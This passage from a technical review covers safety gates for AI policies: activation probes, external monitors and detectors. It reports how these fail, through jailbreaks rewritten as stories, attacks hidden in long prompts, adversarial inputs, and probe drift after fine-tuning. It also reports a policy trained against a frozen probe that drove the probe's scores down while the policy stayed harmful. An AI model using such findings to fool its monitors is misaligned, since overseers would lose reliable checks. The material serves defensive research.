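Developers of deployed systems train on much more varied data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They disguised many of the prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. They compared three ways of reading the activations:

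1. The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens and computes one score.
2. The moving-average probe scores every token. Each running value is half the current score plus half the previous running value, and the gate uses the highest one.
3. The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the last token.

The first two differ most on long prompts. Suppose five consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.024, while the running value reaches 0.87.

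The costs below are rough values that the researchers chose for illustration, as a share of the policy's compute, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the true ones. The separate classifiers are four smaller models from the same family:

| Gate | Added compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the second- and third-smallest |
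| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the second- and third-smallest |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the largest |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | |

The mean and moving-average probes have the same trained weights, so they perform differently only because they combine tokens differently. The information was available to both, but taking the mean diluted it.

The test set contained about 4,000 disguised questions about dangerous biology and 2,500 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. All 2,500 prompts had drawn harmful responses from Claude 3.5 models, but the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet, which might have refused many of them. Prompts that Claude 3 Sonnet would have refused might be easier for its probe to detect than prompts it would have answered. The attackers also had no access to these gates.

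Kramár and colleagues tested how probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash cope with inputs unlike their training data. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations about cyberattacks, along with harmless security questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each gate missed:

| Gate | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Gradually escalating conversations | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
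|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a checking prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checking prompt | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The linear mean probe catches most short attacks but almost none in very long prompts, where harmless code surrounds the harmful request. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest, which nearly solves the problem. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of the long attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive.

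None of these changes solved the problem in the last column. For those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short request into a story, and an automated grader checked that the model's response was harmful. These attacks are the closest the study comes to the policy's own failures, and the selected probe's miss rate on them was five times its rate on short attacks. The increase may come from the story disguise, from the selection of successful attacks, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would need the probe's miss rate on stories that the policy refused.

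Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a checker, has the same weights as the policy, but it missed half as many of the stories as the selected probe. Some of the probe's misses therefore came from its small head or its training, not from the weights it shares. Part of the gap arose because Flash was stricter. It also blocked 14% of short harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe. A linear probe with a moving average missed fewer stories than Flash, at 14%, but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

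Kramár and colleagues conclude that no single method was best on every kind of input. They got their lowest error rates by having a language model handle the cases the probe was uncertain about.

### A robot controller

The branching argument applies equally to policies that act. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the share of successful runs from 57% to 17%. They then trained linear probes on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

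Within failed runs, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly scored 0.496, no better than chance. The activations therefore contained a signal of the coming failure that the baseline didn't detect.

However, the test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar situations. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, even though the tasks and starting positions were still the same.

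A high AUROC also didn't make the probe usable as an alarm. Steps just before a failure are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false warnings than true ones. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal camera image, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per normal run. Some may have been justified, since the robot also failed in 43 of 100 normal runs. But an operator who stopped the robot at each warning would interrupt it about three times per run on average.

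Mahato and Ren tested the probe on the policy's own failures, but they don't report how many passed without a warning. They say a deployment test would need to measure missed failures, false alarms and how much time each warning leaves to act, using new starting positions and seeds. It would also need more reliable failure times, because theirs came from simple rules, for example that the robot had made too little progress over 25 steps, and nobody had checked them by hand.

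## Which inputs defeat policy and gate together?

By the branching argument, a gate on the policy's backbone can't catch a failure if the shared layers give the bad input the same activations as a good one. This can happen when an input is unlike anything in the training data, when a cue that was reliable in training misleads the policy, or when an attacker has altered the input. A gate can also miss such inputs when the activations differ, but in that case a better head on the same backbone might catch them.

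### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Suppose a factory's classifier sorts long screws from short ones, and its training photographs differ only in the length of the screw. The network can classify them all correctly using features that record only length. A pencil on the conveyor belt would then have the same features as a long screw, so the classifier would label it a long screw, and a gate that reads the same features would accept that label.

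This is called feature collapse, a term later papers credit to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that classifiers can learn to discard much of their input because relying on a few coincidental cues may work better on the training data.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the effect with two clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary network trained to separate the clusters mapped the whole plane onto a single line. A marked point that was far from both clusters in the plane ended up on top of one of them.

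They also measured the effect on images, using gates that read a classifier's features and become less confident as an input moves away from the training data in feature space. With one such method, a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly, but its gate separated those images from photographs of house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues constrain the features so that distances between them roughly follow distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′ with features f(x) and f(x′), the goal is

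K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound stops the network from mapping distant inputs to the same features. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would make the classifier generalise poorly.

The upper bound comes from spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The lower bound relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer's own contribution changes by at most half as much as its input, the sum must change by at least half as much as the input. But ten such layers together are guaranteed to preserve only 0.1% of the original distance. Some networks can guarantee a useful lower bound, but they take much more memory and can be hard to train.

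With the constraint, the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959, and for a second method it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained networks had different architectures, which may explain some of the improvement. The constraint also preserves distances between images, which van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge are not very meaningful.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found that a simple gate is enough once the features are constrained. They train an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections, then fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. An input whose features have a low density under these distributions counts as unfamiliar. The table shows how well this gate and two others separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, measured by AUROC. The other two use entropy, a measure of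 how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

| Unfamiliar images | One ordinary network, entropy | One constrained network, feature density | Five separately trained networks, entropy of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |

The density gate shares its whole backbone with the policy, yet it did about as well as five separate networks. Sharing a backbone is therefore much less of a problem if the backbone keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. But an operator can't simply add this protection to a finished policy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that both this method and the 2020 one require changes to the model itself.

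### Known and unknown classes together

A deployed gate has to reject both the policy's errors on familiar inputs and any inputs from classes the policy doesn't know. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested gates on both at once. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, and it misclassified 19% of images from those classes. They also tested it on images from nine datasets of unknown classes. Any answer to an unknown image is wrong, so the share of these images that a gate accepts is its conditional miss rate on them.

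They set each gate's threshold so that it accepted 95% of correct answers. The table shows the percentage of failures that each gate accepted at that threshold:

| Gate | Wrong answers on known classes | Unknown classes, average | Unknown classes similar to known ones | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52 | 43 | 60 | 57 |
| Energy | 70 | 35 | 69 | 29 |
| ViM | 78 | 38 | 80 | 0.3 |
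| SIRC | 54 | 30 | 59 | 5 |

If every image belonged to a known class, a gate that thresholds the highest class probability would have a selective risk of about 11%. At the same threshold, the risk would rise to about 21% if a fifth of the images came from unknown classes.

The energy score is the logarithm of Σexp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the classifier's logits. It was better than the highest class probability at rejecting unknown classes but worse at rejecting the classifier's own errors. Two images with logits (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0) illustrate why. The highest class probability is above 0.999 for the first image but only about 0.5 for the second, where two classes tie. The energy score is 10.0 for the first and 10.7 for the second, so the ambiguous image is scored as slightly more familiar than the clear one.

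ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which familiar images usually vary. SIRC, designed by Xia and Bouganis, starts from the class probabilities and uses a second score, such as the measure ViM adds, mainly when that second score is unusually low. Compared with using the highest class probability, the version of SIRC in the table accepted far fewer unknown images and only slightly more of the classifier's own errors.

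All four gates use the same backbone. The gate based on the highest class probability accepted 57% of random noise, while ViM accepted 0.3%, so the backbone had kept the noise distinct from the known classes, but the highest class probability didn't reflect the difference. For unknown classes similar to known ones, every gate in the table accepted at least 59% of the images. Feature collapse could explain this, but the images may also be hard for any gate to recognise as unknown.

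The highest class probability can fail to distinguish unknown classes from known ones even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the classes it was trained on. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might receive some photographs of foxes. One photograph has a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing a cat. Another has a 9% chance of showing a dog, a 1% chance of showing a cat and a 90% chance of showing a fox. The classifier divides all its probability between cat and dog, so it gives "dog" 0.9 in both cases, and no threshold on that probability can accept the first photograph and reject the second.

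Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, use a similar argument to show that this gate's decisions can be arbitrarily bad. They also derive the best possible gate, which rejects an input x if

a·(1 − p_max(x)) + b·p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

Here p_in(x) and p_out(x) measure how common x is among familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a, b and c depend on the penalties for errors and rejections. If b is 0, this is Chow's rule. The second term distinguishes the fox from the dog, and a second head on the shared backbone could estimate it if the backbone still represents the difference between them.

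Estimating the second term is difficult because developers rarely know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. In the 2024 version of the paper, Narasimhan and colleagues tested gates on equal numbers of CIFAR-100 images and unfamiliar ones. They averaged the risk over all coverage levels and gave accepted unfamiliar images three times the weight of wrong answers on known classes. When the unfamiliar images showed places, a gate using the highest class probability had an average risk of 0.338. A combined gate trained only on familiar images reduced this to 0.324, and one also trained on a varied collection of other photographs reduced it to 0.182. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the gate trained on other photographs did slightly worse than the highest class probability (0.315 compared with 0.307), and the gate trained only on familiar images had the lowest risk, 0.205.

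*SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no efficient algorithm can learn from familiar inputs alone to reject both the policy's errors and unfamiliar inputs. This limit applies to any gate trained only on familiar inputs, whether or not it shares weights with the policy.

### Cues that mislead the policy and its confidence

A policy can also be confidently wrong about inputs from a group it saw in training. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) discusses a classifier that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier that relies on the tube as a sign of fluid can miss fluid in patients who have no tube. The classifier matters most for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. The missing tube can cause both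 the wrong answer and the high confidence in it, and a gate based on that confidence then accepts the error.

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of images and text in which earlier research had found misleading cues. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and the cue, for example patients with fluid but no tube, and gradually raised the confidence threshold. As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the classifier had to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, accuracy fell for the group it classified least accurately. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy for the equivalent group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

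On the last dataset, MultiNLI, the task was to decide how two sentences are logically related, and the cue was the presence of words such as "not". When the classifier answered only half of the questions, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. The error rate among accepted answers fell by 29% in the worst group and by 78% in the next-worst, so the gate helped less where the policy was weaker.

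To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a margin for each answer. With two classes, a classifier that gives its answer a probability p has a confidence of

c = ½·log(p/(1 − p))

The margin is c if the answer is correct and −c if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the system gives a correct answer when the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong answer when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. Raising the threshold removes answers from the middle of the distribution, so its effect on accuracy depends on how quickly the two tails shrink.

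Suppose the margins of both groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The majority group's average margin is 1, and the minority group's is −0.5. The minority makes up 10% of inputs. A threshold of 1 requires p to be at least 0.88:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | 96% | 18% | 90% |
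| Conditional miss rate | 14% | 45% | 24% |

Average accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, but minority accuracy falls by 13. The minority accounts for 60% of the errors that get past the gate, compared with 33% before abstention.

Jones and colleagues prove that this is typical. For a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, abstention never lowers a group's accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time on that group, and never raises it otherwise. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-off group was below 50% before any abstention. Even when abstention helps every group, it tends to widen the accuracy gaps between groups. The gates did substantially worse on the worst-off groups than a reference that accepted the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but ignored group membership.

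These experiments tested only scores based on the classifier's confidence. A separately trained head might still catch the errors if the X-ray network's features represent the fluid.

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the policy instead of the gate. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With these classifiers, abstention consistently raised accuracy on the worst-off group at about the same rate as the reference, though small gaps remained on two datasets. However, someone must label the groups before training, so they need to know in advance which cues might mislead the policy.

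### Inputs that an attacker has altered

An attacker can search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, often by changes too small for people to notice. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tried to detect these inputs with a gate attached to the classifier's own layers.

A small detector network branched off from one layer of a ResNet that had been trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, and it learned to tell original images from altered ones. For attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most attacks, a branch from the middle of the network worked best. The shared layers therefore contained signs of the alteration that the classifier's later layers had not used.

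On larger photographs, the detector was no better than chance against one weak version of an attack. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy. The backbone had therefore kept the information needed to recognise it, and the first detector failed because of its training.

Metzen and colleagues' detector fell to near chance against informed attackers unless it had been trained for such attacks. Many similar detectors have also failed against them.

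It might seem that a gate with its own weights would solve this problem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt it. He treats the policy and the gate as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance e of x, gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance e/2:

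1. Run the system on the altered image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within distance e/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce x̂. The search must succeed, because the system accepts x, which lies within e/2 of x̂. Any image the search finds is within e/2 of x̂ and therefore within e of x. The system is robust at that distance, so any label it gives the image must be correct.

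A converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at e/2 into a detector that is robust at e. Adding a gate can therefore double the distance at which the system is safe, but it can't make a hard problem easy. The proof doesn't depend on how the system computes its outputs, so it applies whether the gate shares every weight with the policy or none.

The theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists, because its construction searches all nearby images, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr's reply is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof. He says that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that the main limit seems to be training data, which his construction doesn't increase.

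Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector reportedly had at least 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% accuracy. Tramèr thinks this is probably because most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

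Results for methods with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem covers only attacks measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for patches stuck onto an image does not. It shows that separate weights don't remove the underlying difficulty, but not that shared and separate gates are equally easy to fool.

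### Failures that separate weights don't prevent

An attacker may be able to fool a separate gate without access to it, using an image altered only to fool the policy. Metzen and colleagues describe earlier research in which adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks with other architectures and networks trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset.

Separate training helps somewhat on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can have high, low or intermediate confidence on the same unfamiliar input, so a second network may be uncertain about an input that the first accepts. But in their results, replacing one ordinary network with five raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images only from 0.894 to 0.921, which closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

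Separate training helps less against misleading cues, because they come from the data. Any network trained on the chest X-rays can learn to treat the tubes used in treatment as a sign of disease. A monitor with its own weights but the same training images may therefore miss the same untreated patients as the policy. A monitor trained only on X-rays taken before treatment could not learn this cue, even if it had the same architecture as the policy.

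Wrong labels in shared training data can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital's records wrongly list a rare type of tumour as benign 95% of the time. A classifier that has learned the records perfectly will call these tumours benign with 0.95 confidence, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 will accept the answer. A separate network trained on the same records will make the same error. If the test labels come from those records too, the evaluation will count most of these joint failures as correct.

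Topics missing from the training data can also defeat both models. If a software library is newer than the training data of both the programmers' assistant and its external monitor, neither model has learned what the library's functions do. The assistant may invent a function, and the monitor may approve it because its name follows the usual conventions. Giving the monitor access to the library's documentation would help more than giving it different weights.

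To estimate how much of the overlap has causes other than shared weights, developers can train a second gate on the same data, with its own backbone and random starting weights, and count the inputs that still defeat both the policy and this gate.

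## What happens to the gate when the policy is trained further?

Developers often keep training a policy after they have built its gate. If the two share a backbone, this training can change the gate's scores even if the gate's own weights stay the same.

### Where the gradients go

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a loss, which measures error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. As before, let φ be the shared backbone, h the policy's remaining layers and r the gate's head. Developers use three main arrangements:

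1. With a fixed probe, they train r once and later fine-tune the policy on a new loss. The gradient of that loss passes through h into φ but never reaches r, so nothing corrects the probe when φ changes. The same change in φ can make the policy comply with a harmful request and lower the request's gate score.
2. In joint training, as in SelectiveNet, they minimise L_policy + λ·L_gate, where λ sets how much the gate's loss counts. The first term trains h, the second trains r, and both train φ. The gate can adapt as φ changes, but the two can still fail together through feature collapse, if φ drops a feature that neither task needs on the training data.
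3. When the gate's score is a training signal, they add it to the policy's loss. The gradient passes back through r, which stays fixed during that step, into φ. For a linear probe with score z = w·φ(x) + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is w. Training therefore pushes the activations in the direction opposite to w, which lowers the score whether or not the reply becomes less harmful.

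In joint training, developers can block the gate's gradient at the branch, so that L_gate trains r but not φ. The gate's training then can't damage the policy's features, but it also can't make them more useful to the gate. The gate can still get worse as the policy trains, because the policy's gradient still changes φ.

To protect the gate, developers can freeze the shared layers and fine-tune only h. This adds no compute, but it leaves fewer layers that can adapt to the new task. Or they can give the gate a frozen copy of the old backbone and let the policy's version change freely. The frozen copy then has to process all the text separately, so a probe on the middle layer would add about half the policy's compute instead of almost none. A frozen copy also keeps any errors the backbone already had.

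### Fixed probes on fine-tuned policies

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harm probes fail at the same time. They trained linear probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions, code, and maths and medical questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the fine-tuned versions.

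The probes read two positions that Zhao and colleagues had also studied, the end of the user's request and the end of the formatting that follows it. Separation here is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores:

| | Probe at the end of the request | Probe at the end of the formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kept where refusal held up (median) | 101% | 87% |
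| Separation kept where refusal weakened (median) | 103% | 38% |
| Harmful requests missed where refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Harmful requests from unfamiliar sources flagged before fine-tuning | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful flagged before fine-tuning | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Activations change most at the end of the formatting, probably because the model computes the first token of its reply there and fine-tuning trains it on replies. The probe at that position also tends to fail on the same requests as the policy. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones averaged 1 before fine-tuning, the requests the policy refused had a median score of 0.62, and those it complied with had a median of 0.39.

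The probe at the end of the request avoids this problem, but it has the worse problem of missing about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, even before fine-tuning. Its near-perfect results on familiar sources partly reflect differences between the datasets that supplied the harmful and harmless requests.

The gate can also deteriorate sooner than the policy. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the probe at the end of the formatting lost half of its separation in the first 25 of 200 training steps, and 55% by the end. At step 25, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. An operator who waits for refusals to drop before checking the gate may therefore check it too late.

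*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested a wider range of updates and probes on two smaller models. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. It also left 14% of the probes with an AUROC below 0.70, which quantisation never did.

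Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 36% for harm probes. The median AUROC of the harm probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 points. Duan didn't measure whether the policy failed on the same prompts. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the information was still there but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

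### A gate that fine-tuning can't reach

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with gates that read text, and studied whether a gate can compensate for fine-tuning that weakens the policy. They made the comparison on replies written by Qwen2.5-32B. Four probes read that model's activations, and two separate language models read the text. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned for the task, and the other was Qwen3Guard, an existing harm classifier with four billion parameters.

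They tested each gate on complete replies, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe ones, and on replies as they were being written. The harmful replies are the policy's own failures, so the miss rates in this table are conditional miss rates:

| Gate | Complete replies: harmful missed / safe flagged | Replies in progress: harmful missed / safe flagged | Added operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
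| Mean probe | 1.4% / 19.0% | 9.2% / 8.1% | 2.3 million |
| Last-token probe | 4.6% / 10.4% | 38.2% / 14.5% | 10,000 |
| Rolling probe | 3.8% / 12.2% | 8.7% / 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 3.2% / 14.5% | 17.6% / 4.7% | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% / 6.2% | 42.5% / 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 3.2% / 5.6% | 5.2% / 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |

On complete replies, the text-based gates were more accurate than the probes, which missed few harmful replies but flagged two to four times as many safe ones as intended. On replies in progress, the rolling probe, which uses the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens, raised the fewest false alarms. Qwen3Guard missed fewer harmful replies than the rolling probe and typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through, compared with 14%, but it added about 760,000 times as many operations.

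To make Qwen2.5-14B safer, Guan and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. When they then fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions, the average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking every reply flagged by a rolling probe cut the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Having the policy rewrite flagged replies worked equally well.

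However, this gate shared no weights with the policy. Guan and colleagues passed each finished reply through an unmodified Qwen2.5-32B, and the probe read that model's activations. Fine-tuning the policy therefore couldn't change the gate, just as it couldn't change a gate built on a frozen copy of the policy's backbone. The result doesn't show that a probe on the 14B policy's own activations would still have worked after fine-tuning. The setup also lost the compute savings of sharing weights, because each reply needed an extra pass through a model more than twice the policy's size.

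The benefit didn't depend on reading activations either. In a similar test with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with no further fine-tuning, the two jailbreaks succeeded 18.5% and 9.6% of the time without a gate. The rolling probe reduced these rates to 2.2% and 3.5%, and Qwen3Guard, which doesn't read the policy's activations, reduced them to 2.2% and 1.6%. None of the attacks targeted the gates.

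Before the 14B policy's instruction fine-tuning, blocking had reduced jailbreak success from 5.8% to 2.1%, so the gate missed about 36% of the jailbreaks that succeeded against the policy. After fine-tuning, it missed about 8%. The failures left after safety training were apparently harder for the gate to catch than those that fine-tuning brought back, although the 36% is based on only a few dozen failures. Joint failures still doubled, from 2.1% to 4.2% of attempts, because the policy failed much more often. Joint failures can therefore increase even when the gate is frozen and its scores for the same text don't change.

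### Training the policy to lower its gate's score

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as the only signal for making a policy safer. The harmfulness experiments start with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, and with Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. The procedure is:

1. Train a probe to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones in a labelled dataset.
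2. Have the policy reply to new prompts, and compute the probe's score z for each token of the replies.
3. Update the policy to reduce the average of max(0, 1 + z), which reaches zero only when every score is −1 or lower. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the policy's answers on ordinary requests.
4. Either leave the probe frozen or update it on the policy's new activations for the labelled replies. Then return to step 2.

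When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the policy's average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless replies in the same direction until the harmful ones crossed the threshold. In the Llama experiment, the frozen probe eventually flagged none of the harmful replies, a conditional miss rate of 100%.

A policy can shift its activations like this without changing its behaviour. Lee and Kondor point out that adding the same vector to every final-layer activation leaves the outputs unchanged if the readout's biases compensate. The probe in this experiment read an earlier layer, but later layers could compensate in a similar way.

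Updating the probe after each step prevented this, because the threshold moved with the activations. During training, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Harmfulness fell substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level. Training a new probe from scratch after each step worked about as well.

However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the policy's responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies, especially from Mistral, contained fake code or broke down into repetition. The loss penalises signs of harm but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

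Training against dishonesty probes had better side effects. The study tested Qwen3-14B on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training against one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several. Its replies remained coherent.

After training with updated probes, newly trained linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. On MASK itself, new probes scored 0.69 to 0.72, but a probe on the original model had reached only 0.73.

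These tests measured whether the backbone still separated labelled examples, not how many of the trained policy's remaining failures a new probe would catch. Those failures may be harder to detect, as they were in the policies that Chua and colleagues repaired. Good separation also doesn't show that the policy has improved, since new probes in the frozen-probe experiments separated the examples about as well even though the policy was still harmful.

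Training a policy against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor without behaving any better. Developers who train against a probe therefore need a gate that was not used in that training.

### Moving a probe to the next version

If an update changes the backbone, the operator can train a new probe on labelled examples. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. That is a lenient standard, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

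A proof by Lee and Kondor helps explain why such a simple map can work. If two models always produce the same outputs, then under standard conditions an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. An updated model produces somewhat different outputs, so the relationship holds only approximately.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a way to move probes from one model to another without fitting a map between their activations. Bakker and Louizos choose several hundred example inputs, called anchors. They describe each new input by the angles between its activations and each anchor's, and train the probe on these angles. If an update rotated all the activations by 90 degrees, an ordinary probe would fail, but the angles would stay the same. The method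 also works between models of different sizes, because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors. To use the probe on another model, the operator only has to run that model on the anchors.

On average, the moved probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on safety monitoring, 88% on mathematics and 91% on predicting the correct answers to trivia questions. On one safety dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. In a separate test on two Qwen models, the angle-based probes also withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary probes.

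An operator can move a probe to a new model without labels, but the probe can fail there, and the operator needs labels to find out. When Bakker and Louizos moved their mathematics probes to GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.524, barely better than chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.785.

An operator should re-validate the gate after every update that trains the weights, using failures of the updated policy and the threshold in use. Checking AUROC alone could miss a serious problem. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the probe at the end of the formatting kept an AUROC of at least 0.981 in every fine-tuned model, even though its old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusal had weakened. Choosing a new threshold might have been enough to repair the probe.

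Operators with many probes can check the most vulnerable ones first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated policy. When only 30% of the probes could be re-checked, this method found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Quantised models need at least a quick check too, since some types of quantisation caused large drops in about 3% of tests.

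## Does adding a separate model help, and what does it cost?

Operators can run both a probe on the policy and an external monitor. This helps more when the two gates rarely miss the same policy failures, but it takes more compute and causes more false alarms.

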